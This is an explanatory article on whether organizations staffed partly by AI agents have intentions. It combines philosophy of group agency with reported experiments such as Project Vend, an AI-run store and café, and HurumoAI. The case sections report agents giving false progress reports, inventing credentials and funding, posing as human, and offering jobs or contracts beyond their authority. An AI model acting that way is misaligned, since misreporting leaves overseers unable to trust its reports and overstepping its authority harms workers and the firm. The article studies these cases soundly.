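# Hybrid human-AI organizations: whose intentions do they carry out?

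## What is a hybrid organization, and how can an organization intend anything?

A hybrid organization is a firm, team or public agency in which people fill some of the roles and AI agents fill others. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a given goal over many steps and chooses at least some of the means itself. A role is a position with set tasks and powers, such as buyer or complaints officer, which different holders can fill in turn. A firm whose staff use AI software to write their letters faster is not hybrid in this sense, since people still hold every role. (Management scholars also use the phrase for bodies that mix commercial and charitable aims, which is a separate subject.)

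People routinely talk about organizations as if they had minds. A newspaper reports that a retailer wants to leave a market, or a court asks what a company knew. Such talk puzzled philosophers long before organizations used AI agents, because an organization has no brain with which to want or know anything. When people held every role, someone who doubted that the company itself could intend something could still look for the intention among its people. Once AI agents hold some of the roles, there may be no person who had the intention.

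Suppose a wholesaler sells catering supplies to restaurants and cafés. It has twelve posts: an owner, three managers (for operations, sales and finance), three buyers, two pricing clerks and three people who handle complaints. An outside contractor runs the warehouse and the vans. First, an AI agent replaces the buyers, with instructions to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. A year later, a second agent starts setting prices to meet a profit margin target, and after that a third starts answering complaints and deciding on refunds. The owner and the three managers stay. The firm still drops suppliers and refuses refunds, and outsiders still describe these as the firm's own acts.

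Suppose the pricing agent raises prices for small cafés so steeply that most of them go elsewhere, and the margin improves because small orders cost a lot to deliver. Nobody at the firm ever discussed this. Whether the wholesaler intended to get rid of its small customers depends on what an organization has to be like to intend anything.

### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give an influential account of group agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They first define an agent without mentioning groups, then ask whether some groups fit the definition. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) restates the conditions. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue what it wants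 in line with what it believes. List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there.

This definition is functionalist: a state counts as a belief or a desire because of how it guides action, whatever it is made of. It doesn't require consciousness. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List counts a thermostat as a trivial case and sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated robot couldn't qualify. A suitably organized group can qualify too. At the wholesaler, the stock ledger and the demand forecast function as beliefs, the margin target functions as a desire, and the orders and price lists are the acts. The definition applies equally whether a clerk or a program keeps the forecast.

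Many groups fail the test. The people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment hold no beliefs as a group. Workers on strike act together and may even share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a group is an agent. We have independent grounds for assuming that a human being is an agent, so we tolerate a good deal of odd behaviour before we abandon that assumption. We have no such grounds for a group. If its behaviour makes no systematic sense in terms of beliefs and desires, as in a stampede, then it is not an agent at all, rather than an irrational one. A group can still be an agent despite local lapses of reason or disagreement among its members about its goals.

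To count as a group agent, the wholesaler has to meet the rationality condition, not just have agents in it. If the purchasing agent kept stocking up on goods that the pricing agent was pricing out of the market, and nobody reconciled the two, the firm would at some point be better described as several agents trading under one name.

An older account, Peter French's *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), addresses how something one person does at a desk becomes something the company does. French's answer is the "corporate internal decision structure", which has two parts. The first is the chart of positions and levels, which fixes who may decide what and who answers to whom. The second is a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognizing a decision as the company's. When a buyer signs an order within her limit and by the usual procedure, the same act can be truly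 described as her signing and as the company ordering. If she orders the same goods for her own kitchen, only the first description is true. The company's reasons can also differ from hers. The company may order cooking oil because stocks are low, while she signs because she wants to clear her desk by Friday.

Charts and recognition rules describe posts and procedures, so they need little change when an AI agent takes over the buyer's post. But French had in mind a structure that turns human acts into company decisions, and it takes a further argument to show that a program's output can play the same role. Another, more ordinary difficulty with his account is that the official chart may be a poor guide to how a company decides. If the sales manager has always overruled the pricing clerks by telephone, those calls are part of the real decision structure, and one would have to watch the firm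 at work to discover them.

### Three things that "the group intends" can mean

Even with the conditions for agency in place, a sentence about what a group wants or intends remains ambiguous. List separates three readings.

An aggregate attitude summarizes what the individuals in a group think, using some rule such as a majority or an average. "The staff want a shorter week" is true in this sense if most of the wholesaler's staff want one. A different rule can give a different answer. The group need not be organized, or even aware that it is a group. List's examples include a generation of teenagers liking Facebook.

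An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe the others hold it, and so on. The owner of the wholesaler has authority over credit because everyone there believes she has the final say and knows that everyone else believes it too. List makes the same point about presidents and judges, whose powers depend on common recognition of their office.

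A corporate attitude belongs to the group itself as an agent, and it guides what the group does. For example, if the wholesaler's owner and managers have adopted a plan to open a second depot, budgeted for it and instructed an estate agent, the wholesaler intends to open the depot, even if half the staff have never heard of it. List adds that a state, through its intelligence services, may act on beliefs about matters most citizens have never thought about.

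Only corporate attitudes presuppose a group agent, but the three readings are easy to confuse. If most of the wholesaler's remaining people said in a survey that they value the small cafés, that would establish an aggregate attitude, but not what the firm intends to do about the cafés.

We cannot, in general, derive a firm's corporate attitude from the aggregate one by letting the firm believe whatever most of its decision-makers believe. List shows why with a small table, adapted here to the wholesaler. Suppose the firm should buy cooking oil early if, and only if, the price is about to rise and there is room to store it. The three managers judge as follows.

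| | The price will rise | There is room | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales manager | Yes | No | No |
| Finance manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each manager's views are consistent, the majority view is inconsistent because it accepts both claims but rejects their conjunction. The firm can't base a purchasing policy on that. One repair that List describes is to take the majority view on each of the two claims and deduce the rest. The firm then buys early, based on a judgement that two of its three managers reject.

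List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. Daniel Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (2024) gives the four conditions in their result. Universal domain requires the procedure to handle any combination of coherent individual opinions. Collective rationality requires its results to be consistent and complete. Anonymity requires it to ignore whose opinion is whose. Systematicity requires it to settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that proposition. When the propositions are logically connected, as they are in the table, no procedure meets all four conditions, so a group must relax at least one to be an agent. Deducing the answer from the premises gives up systematicity. Most firms let the owner decide, which gives up anonymity.

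### What the group's attitudes depend on

Even if a company can hold a view that most of its managers reject, List and Pettit argue that the view still depends on the company's members. Their thesis is that the "attitudes and actions of a group agent supervene on the contributions of its members" (quoted in Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, 2020, *Hybrid collective intentionality*). One set of facts supervenes on another when the first can't differ without some difference in the second. The dependence is holistic, meaning that the wholesaler's view on early buying follows from its managers' views on the whole web of related questions and how they combine them, not from their views on early buying alone. List compares this to the way a person's mental states, according to many philosophers, depend on the brain without matching it piece by piece.

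List and Pettit argue that a difference in structure between organizations also shows up in their members, even though structure can seem separate from them. Two groups whose members hold identical opinions can reach different decisions because one votes and the other obeys a boss. On their account, the members of these groups still differ, because only those in the first are disposed to count votes.

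AI staff create a problem for the thesis. Imagine two copies of the wholesaler with the same four people, who have the same thoughts and habits. In one copy, the pricing agent forecasts that small cafés will accept a steep price rise. In the other, a slightly different version of the agent forecasts that they won't, and prices stay the same. If a company's belief about its customers is whatever state guides its pricing, these two companies believe different things even though their people are exactly alike. Counting the AI agent as a member, and its forecast as one of the contributions, would rescue the thesis. But the thesis would then no longer tie the company's mind to the minds of people, which was much of its appeal. If the agent is instead an instrument, like a pair of scales, the difference between the two companies arises outside the membership and the thesis fails as it stands. It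 is hard to see how the people's willingness to let the agent's prices stand could play the role that the habit of counting votes played before, since they are equally willing in both copies.

List's later paper contains most of the premises for this argument, although he does not apply them to hybrid organizations. He holds that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act, yet the wholesaler's AI purchasing agent places orders at night while all four people are asleep. He also holds that the attitudes of a fairly autonomous AI system do not supervene on any human being's attitudes. Designers and operators influence such a system causally, whereas people make up a group agent. A hybrid organization combines the two relations, since it is made up partly of people and perhaps partly of AI systems that people only influence causally.

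Brouwer and colleagues argue that when taxi companies replace their dispatchers with software, the resulting decisions are still the companies' own. They also imagine that Starbucks believes it is the right time to expand in Namibia because the head of the relevant division believes it. Starbucks then adopts planning software and a policy of following whatever the software recommends. They argue that the company still has its belief, though the belief now rests on the software's output. They have further counterexamples that involve no computers, such as a transport board that can decide nothing until a non-member opens the session. The Starbucks case is hypothetical, and it is convenient for their argument because the software gives all the same verdicts that the humans gave before. It also depends on functionalism. A reader who thinks that believing something requires understanding it will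 say that Starbucks no longer believes anything about Namibia and is only following the software's output.

### Is it only shorthand?

Some philosophers agree with that reader. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, wrote in 1975 that talk of group minds is "plainly metaphorical". He held that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are determined to resist it. Seumas Miller, whose view Shussett summarizes, uses "intention" only for what an individual believes he can bring about by acting alone, and explains joint action by ends that several individuals each have. On this sort of view, "the wholesaler intends to open a depot" is shorthand for a statement about the owner and her managers.

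The oil decision is a problem for the simplest version, because the firm acts on the judgement that both conditions hold even though most of its managers do not judge that both hold. A sceptic can still offer a longer paraphrase, in which the managers adopted a procedure and agreed to abide by the result. List's main reply therefore relies on how we explain behaviour rather than on the table. He argues that economists cannot make sense of how firms behave, and international relations scholars cannot make sense of how states behave, without treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. So we have a provisional reason to think that firms and states are agents. The reason is provisional because a better theory might explain their behaviour without treating them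 as agents.

Critics have attacked the further claim that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's core argument for this claim is invalid, because although a group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs may depend on what they think about other matters, it does not follow that the group is irreducible or unpredictable. That seems right. Anyone who knows the three managers' opinions and the rule for combining them can work out that the wholesaler will buy early. But a thing that reduces to its parts can still exist and act, so the objection is compatible with corporate intentions of a more modest kind.

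Nobody at the firm aimed to lose the small cafés, so in this case the shorthand doesn't stand for any person's intention. The sceptic can accept this and say that there was no intention to lose them, only an owner who wanted a better margin and a program that found a way to get it. This is a respectable answer for a firm with twelve posts and one owner. For years her own plans explained nearly everything the business did, and List's argument supports group agency only where it is needed to explain something. But each job that passes to an AI agent weakens the sceptic's position, because it makes the owner's intentions less useful for predicting what the firm will do. A competitor who wants to predict the next price list would do better to ask what the firm is aiming at and what data it has than to ask the owner about her plans.

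### Source, steering and ascription

The subject divides into three questions, which people tend to run together when they ask what a company "really" wanted.

According to planning theory, an intention takes more than beliefs and desires, because it is also a commitment that more specific plans then fill in. The owner committed the firm to a margin, and the pricing agent supplied the plan that drove the cafés away. The question is whether that plan carries out her intention, adds one she never had, or merely has a side effect.

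List names three ways in which people can bear responsibility for what a group or an AI system does, which are by enacting it, by authorizing it, or by designing the arrangement that produced it. The owner no longer enacts the prices, but she still authorizes them in the sense that she could switch the agent off. How much control this gives her depends on whether she sees the prices in time and understands their effects.

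Others may ascribe the intention to different parties. A café owner who has lost a supplier will blame the wholesaler, the managers may blame whoever sold them the software, and a court will apply its own rules about whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. They can all do this without first settling the questions of source and steering, so the firm can end up answering for an aim that none of its people formed or could have stopped.

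## Which roles have AI agents taken over?

AI agents in real businesses have already done the three jobs the wholesaler handed over: buying, pricing and answering complaints. They have also hired staff and, in a limited sense, dismissed them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from very small businesses that researchers or journalists set up as experiments. The majority of these involved Andon Labs, a start-up founded in 2023 that tests AI agents by giving them real money and premises.

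An agent's job title doesn't reliably show how much of the role it has taken over. A buyer who needs a signature for every order has less of the role than one who can order on a company card without approval. So it matters who set the agent's goal, who chose the means and who could have stopped it, as well as how the business performed.

### A shop run by Claude

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was given written instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer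 customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

People kept the physical work and more of the buying than Claudius had been told. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. Claudius could change checkout prices by itself but needed someone at Andon Labs to cooperate before it could buy anything.

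The shop lost money. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes. Nearly all of them were staff, and when one questioned the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer. Anthropic could not say what had caused this.

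Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, a disposition from that training conflicted with the goal the shop's founders had written down, and customers benefited.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), explains that the company gave Claudius no means of payment so that it would always check with a human before buying. The company also added two agents: Clothius, which designed and ordered merchandise, and Seymour Cash, which managed Claudius as chief executive, though it held no legal office. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

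People still had to step in. The agents were about to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January when an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Claudius offered another employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. After a muddled vote on what to call the new chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff named Mihir had been elected to the job, and the project's overseers had to take back control. The onion contract is the most worrying case, because the employee who stopped it knew about the law by chance.

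Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support. But six months later, Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubted humans could run the machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, but he conceded that agents do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are messier.

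### A store and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs began opening businesses in which an agent manages people. Andon Market, a gift and book shop in San Francisco, opened on 1 April with an agent called Luna in charge, which runs on Claude models. The lab gave Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to open a store and turn a profit. Luna picks the products and sets the prices, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the store's chief executive. Luna advertised the jobs, held about twenty interviews by video call and chose whom to hire.

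The lab, not Luna, signed the lease, formally employs the workers, and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) also describes a monitoring system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Lab staff can then intervene through Slack.

In August the lab announced that Luna had fired an employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it gave the worker warnings and extra training but, as Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports, took no contractual action. People at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and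 people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

In this case, people raised the question, pointed Luna to the relevant rule and had the last word, although Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. If a shift supervisor had written the same recommendation after the same prompting from head office, we would not normally say the supervisor had fired anyone. But Petersson said the lab would have intervened only if the decision had been illegal or unethical, so Luna's judgement may well have settled the outcome once someone asked for it.

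The store had made sales but no profit. Its balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). The loss is limited evidence about Luna's management, because the lab signed the lease. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, which is about equal to the whole loss if it came out of the same account.

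The café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona. A member of Andon Labs' staff told the Associated Press that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack. It also made its own deals. Andon Labs said in a post of 4 May, summarized in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, that one customer had paid $952 for 300 vouchers so he could give away free coffee, and that a start-up had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

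The same Andon Labs post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered supplies badly. The agent bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The lab says this happened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent has no record of an old order once it falls outside that limit.

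The baristas have some say in how the café is run. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the two, told Dagens PS (*Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*) that he was free to give his opinions and add his own items to the menu, and that Mona was a surprisingly good manager. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June (*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026), he had recently persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance, because they went off before anyone bought them. He had also noticed that Mona, which used to be relaxed, now asked for every box to be counted and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Andon Labs had in effect replaced the manager under the same name by switching Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to compare the two models.

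By that visit the café had 18,486 kronor left of its initial 300,000 (about $28,000), although the Associated Press had put the budget at $21,000. Some of the early spending went on setup. But in November Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the fees for running the model matched or exceeded its revenue on many days.

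### A start-up staffed by agents

At HurumoAI, AI agents filled office jobs. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded the company as an experiment for his podcast and made himself chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle. Other agents served as technology chief, head of sales and marketing, head of human resources and junior sales associate. Each had an email address, a phone number and a Slack account. Ratliff asked them to create an app, and within three months they had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, which browses the web for people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary.

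The agents also reported work that nobody had done. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Ash, the technology chief, once gave Ratliff a detailed report of a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development had taken place. Kyle invented a Stanford degree for itself and a seven-figure investment for the company. When an agent made something up, the invention went into its memory, and the agent then treated it as fact. Ratliff guessed that about a tenth of what the agents told him was false, and he ended up with more work than before because he had to check everything.

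Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, and put the marketing agent, Megan, in charge of her. The agents gave her tasks and then forgot they had. The human resources agent sent her eleven messages in one minute to ask how she was getting on. Megan dismissed her by voicemail and then wrote to her on Slack as if she still worked there. (Andon Labs said that Luna was the first AI boss it knew of to dismiss a human, but Megan probably did so earlier, if a voicemail counts.) Julia did say that she felt less judged by the agents than she would have by human colleagues.

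In WIRED's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, Ratliff describes a phone call from Ash which implied that the agents were talking among themselves and deciding things he had not asked for. Yet he also found that they could rarely keep a piece of work going without repeated prompting. Both can be true if an agent acts when it receives a message, whether from a person or another agent, and does little otherwise. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates before he shut them down. Luna fits the same pattern, since it took no action over the latecomer until the lab asked.

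| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Who could stop the agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claudius | Andon Labs, which handled every purchase | The shop lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash | The people who checked purchases, and the project's overseers | Loss-making weeks largely ended, but staff had to correct several decisions |
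| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Luna | Andon Labs, through alerts and Slack | Sales but no profit by August 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Mona, with suggestions from the baristas | Andon Labs, which also changed the model | No profit by November 2026 |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff | The agents, with frequent prompting from Ratliff | Ratliff | An app with some users, no income, false reports |

In each of these businesses, people set the overall goal and could shut the agent down, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to reach the goal. None of the businesses yet pursues an aim that people couldn't have stopped. They are also unusually well supervised. At the café, for example, a research lab reads the manager's messages.

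A demonstration like this can show that an agent is able to do a job at least once under the trial's conditions, and it can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. It doesn't show how common such arrangements are or how well the agent manages compared with a person. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café is billed as a "controlled experiment", but many new cafés lose money, and without a similar café under a human manager it is hard to know how much of the loss Mona caused. The stories are also selective, because an order of unwanted tinned tomatoes is more likely to be reported than a month of correct bread orders. Results also go out of date quickly. Within a year Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks, so the 2025 model's mistakes are weak evidence about what a current one would do.

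### Do several agents do better than one?

Businesses that use several agents tend to organize them like human staff, with a manager above specialists. Project Vend gives some reason to doubt that this helps. After the manager agent, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credit doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it was supposed to correct, so it had many of the same blind spots. Clothius worked out better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job. The most helpful changes were better tools and making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before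 quoting a price.

This wasn't a clean comparison, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period. Researchers can hold more things fixed in a simulation. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending business. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) compares seven ways of organizing agents on the same 8,000 simulated office tasks. It also includes runs with real language models on work such as software repair and legal review.

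Liu scores each form by what he calls collective efficiency:

quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

Here λ is the weight given to cost. The cost includes computing, checking, management and what Liu calls contextual transaction cost, which is the cost of getting the information behind a task from one agent to another in usable form. A summary that leaves out a crucial detail adds to this cost, as does an answer the next agent has to verify from scratch. Adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, variety and checking exceed the added costs and risks.

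In Liu's simulations, forms modelled on human organizations often do worse when they add handoffs that lose information, or discussion among agents that make the same errors. Forms in which agents work from a shared record, or adapt their organization to the task, do better. Claudius and its manager fit this pattern fairly well. Members of a human committee usually have somewhat different experience, whereas copies of one model may all give the same opinion. Liu presents the simulations as evidence about mechanisms rather than about how AI systems in general perform, and the results depend on assumptions about how often agents make the same mistake.

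Liu's score also doesn't separately measure whether the agents followed their instructions, even though a team could produce good work cheaply while ignoring a rule its owner cared about. There is only weak evidence on this from the shops, and it is not encouraging. Seymour Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval but then gave it freely, and Luna forgot a policy it had written.

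### Large organizations

Large companies rarely let journalists watch their AI agents at work, so most of what is known about those agents comes from the companies' own reports and from surveys. Forecasts are easier to find. Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI could already run a vending machine company, and could perhaps run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He advised large firms to let an AI run a shadow copy of the company and see where it fails, from which they would learn much more than from his estimates.

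A company's report on its own use of AI agents needs careful reading. Suppose a large retailer announces that an AI agent now leads half of its purchasing under human supervision, up from almost none a year earlier. The retailer can see records that outsiders cannot, and noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a steep rise. But if the retailer also chose what counts as leading, had the agent rate its own work, and sold the same agent to other firms, the figure would be decent evidence that the agent's part in purchasing had grown a lot, and weaker evidence for the exact share. The figure would also not show how much the supervisors do, since they could be questioning every order or only glancing at the list.

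A survey covers many more companies in much less detail. Asking large firms every year whether they are scaling AI agents (extending them across the business) can show that agents are spreading among such firms, at least in the respondents' view. The answers are much less informative about roles. A company whose agents draft replies for staff to send could truthfully say it is scaling agents, and so could one whose agents settle complaints that no person reads, but only the second has given an agent a job that a person used to do.

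## Is an AI agent a member of the organization or its instrument?

The wholesaler's three buyers were members of the firm, and their choice of a supplier was part of how the firm chose. The AI purchasing agent now does their work, but that alone doesn't make it a member of the firm, just as a washing machine doesn't become a member of the household by replacing a laundress.

Suppose the agent cancels a standing order with a local flour mill and switches to an importer who charges 4% less. Nobody at the wholesaler asked for this or read the new order before it went out, and the operations manager learns of it when the miller calls to complain. The wholesaler has certainly changed supplier, but it is less clear whether the agent acted as a tool that somebody used, an extension of somebody's mind, a proxy acting for the firm from outside, or a member of the firm.

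### A tool, or part of somebody's mind

An instrument is something that a group or its members use, and it has no standing in the group's decisions. The warehouse scales are an instrument, and the purchasing agent resembles one in many ways. The owner can change its instructions or switch it off without having to consult it. The agent works while everyone is asleep, but it can still be an instrument, just as a householder who sets a mousetrap is still using it overnight.

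But the householder decided what the trap would do when she set it, whereas nobody at the wholesaler had decided anything about the mill. The owner wanted full shelves at the lowest cost, and she left the agent to compare suppliers, weigh the risk of late deliveries and choose. If she said that she had used the agent to drop the mill, she would be claiming a decision she never made. The instrument view better fits an arrangement like the first Project Vend shop, where Claudius could buy nothing until someone at Andon Labs cooperated. If the operations manager studied every order and sent only those she agreed with, the choice of supplier would be hers, and the agent would only be giving her information.

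Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, rejects both the view that AI is just a tool and the view that it is a subject like a human being. He treats AI as an extension of human agency. The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that thinking can extend beyond the head, as when Otto, a man with a failing memory, relies on his notebook. Noller applies this idea to purposes and actions. AI systems learn from data that people produced and use what they learn for ends that people set. He argues that an AI system always needs such an end from outside, because only autonomous human beings can supply one.

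The wholesaler's operations manager is the most obvious person for the agent to extend, but she doesn't use it the way Otto uses his notebook. He consults the notebook all the time, whereas she looks at the agent's records only when something has gone wrong, and she learned about the mill from the miller. The owner set the goal but knows even less about flour. Noller doesn't have to choose between them, because he allows that the purposes may be collective, and the agent more plausibly extends the firm's purposes than one person's. Yet the buyers also worked towards a goal that the owner had set. They could have set their own goals too, which on Noller's account no AI system can do, but they didn't need to do so to belong to the firm.

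Brouwer and colleagues argue against always treating a machine as an extension of the nearest person. Their example is airport security, an organization of guards who patrol, search passengers and watch video feeds, along with cameras, luggage scanners and metal detectors. Its uniforms and coffee machines contribute little to what it believes, but a camera can contribute a good deal, because its software may classify a shape as dangerous and raise an alarm that the organization acts on. Brouwer and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right to describe a metal detector as an extension of the guard beside it, so that its contribution reaches the organization only through her. But if a second guard stood where the camera hangs and shouted when he saw a weapon, nobody would call him an extension of the guard who heard him. Brouwer and colleagues find it "somewhat chauvinistic" to treat the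 camera differently without an independent reason. Some contributions also don't pass through a person at all. For example, safety doors may close automatically on a passenger who has set off an alarm, and the paper counts this as an intentional action of airport security.

They would rather say that the equipment extends the mind of the whole organization. The same reasoning applies to the flour order, since a human buyer who dropped the mill overnight would not have been an extension of her manager's mind either. But that doesn't make the purchasing agent a member. A motion sensor is hardly a member of airport security, even though it can feed information into the organization's decisions much as a human lookout could. Brouwer and colleagues are clear that it need not be an agent to do this.

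### What outsiders contribute

People who don't belong to an organization can also help to settle what it thinks. Brouwer and colleagues take two cases from the philosopher Brian Epstein. In one, shareholders' votes are weighted by how many shares they own, so the same opinions can lead to opposite decisions if the shares are distributed differently. In the other, the board of the Massachusetts Bay transport authority can set subway fares only after a parliamentarian, who is not on the board, has gavelled it into session. If she hasn't, the members may all agree to raise fares without having decided anything, and they may not know it.

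Epstein offers both cases against List and Pettit's thesis that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. List and Pettit can reply that the difference in the first case lies in the shareholders, who are disposed to count votes by shares. That reply is much harder to make about the board, whose members could be exactly alike whether or not the gavel has fallen. The parliamentarian makes a difference, but that doesn't make her a member, because the authority can surely decide for itself who sits on its board.

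Brouwer and colleagues add a case in which outsiders supply the whole attitude. A company retains a law firm to deal with any legal trouble. When trouble comes, the lawyers take a position, which becomes the company's position even if nobody at the company could follow it or has tried. The company's people contributed by hiring the lawyers, but their choice did not determine the position. Two companies with exactly similar staff could have hired in the same way and ended up with different positions because their lawyers reasoned differently.

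These cases help with the puzzle about the two copies of the wholesaler, where List and Pettit's thesis seemed to survive only if we counted the pricing agent as a member. The law firm seems to be a good counterexample to the thesis. If it is, the thesis already fails for organizations without AI agents, so it gives us no reason to count AI agents as members.

We also can't infer that the purchasing agent is a member from the fact that it determines what the wholesaler believes about flour. The lawyers determine what the company believes about its lawsuit, even though they work for someone else.

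Brouwer and colleagues decide whose states count by imagining an ideal interpreter who knows every physical fact about an organization and its surroundings. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what the organization does, given its evidence. With a human being, the interpreter already knows roughly what counts as seeing or doing something. Organizations differ too much for that, so the interpreter tries different accounts of how information flows through the organization and leads to action, and keeps the one that makes its conduct most reasonable, other things being equal. For example, an airline's evidence includes the opinions of its head of in-flight catering on breakfast cereal, but not those of an aircraft buyer, whose opinions on cereal have no regular effect on what the airline does. If an electricity company handles its accounts automatically,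 its beliefs about a customer's balance depend on the state of its computer system, whatever its staff think.

By this method, the purchasing agent's forecasts count as the wholesaler's beliefs about flour, while the operations manager's private hunches count only if they affect an order. But Brouwer and colleagues deliberately separate what shapes an organization's attitudes from what belongs to the organization. They leave open whether to redraw organizations' boundaries to match what shapes their attitudes, or to let each organization's own conventions decide who is a member.

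### Acting for the firm from outside

Lawyers are proxies. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) explains how one agent's act can count as another's, starting with a spokesperson. A group appoints her and gives her a message. When she delivers it, the group has announced something, but only because the group authorized her and the audience recognizes her role.

Many proxies have more freedom than this. If Ludwig gives someone power of attorney to invest his money as she sees fit, he counts as buying the shares she picks, although he never intended to buy those particular ones. Some proxies can also appoint further proxies. The flour order looks very similar. The owner authorized the agent to buy, suppliers know that its orders commit the wholesaler, and the wholesaler has bought from an importer whom none of its people had in mind.

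The proxy view also explains why some of an agent's acts are not the firm's. Claudius's offer of a job as a security guard, for example, was not the shop's, because nobody had authorized Claudius to hire. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, adds that a principal can only pass on powers it has. Nobody could therefore have authorized Claudius to hire a guard at an illegal wage.

But a proxy has to accept its role. Ludwig contrasts such roles with that of a prisoner of war, which captors assign without the prisoner's agreement and enforce with threats. For Garcia-Godinez, a proxy is an autonomous agent who takes on an obligation by accepting the role. A dog can't be a proxy because its owner can't authorize it to act for him, even if he has to pay for the damage it does.

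The purchasing agent is a harder case than the dog. It keeps to its spending limit and, if asked, will state that it buys on the wholesaler's behalf. If accepting a role means being consistently disposed to respect its limits, a reliable agent could do that, though Luna, which lost track of its own attendance policy, might not qualify. But if accepting a role requires having been able to decline it, the purchasing agent probably has not accepted its role, since its makers trained it to follow instructions and the owner then instructed it.

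The suppliers don't need to settle this before they deliver the flour. Ludwig points out that people can also give an object a function by agreeing to treat it in a certain way, as they do with banknotes and royal seals. The wholesaler and its suppliers could agree to treat any order from a certain account as the wholesaler's order, however it came about. The order would then bind the firm without the agent being a proxy.

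### Membership by function

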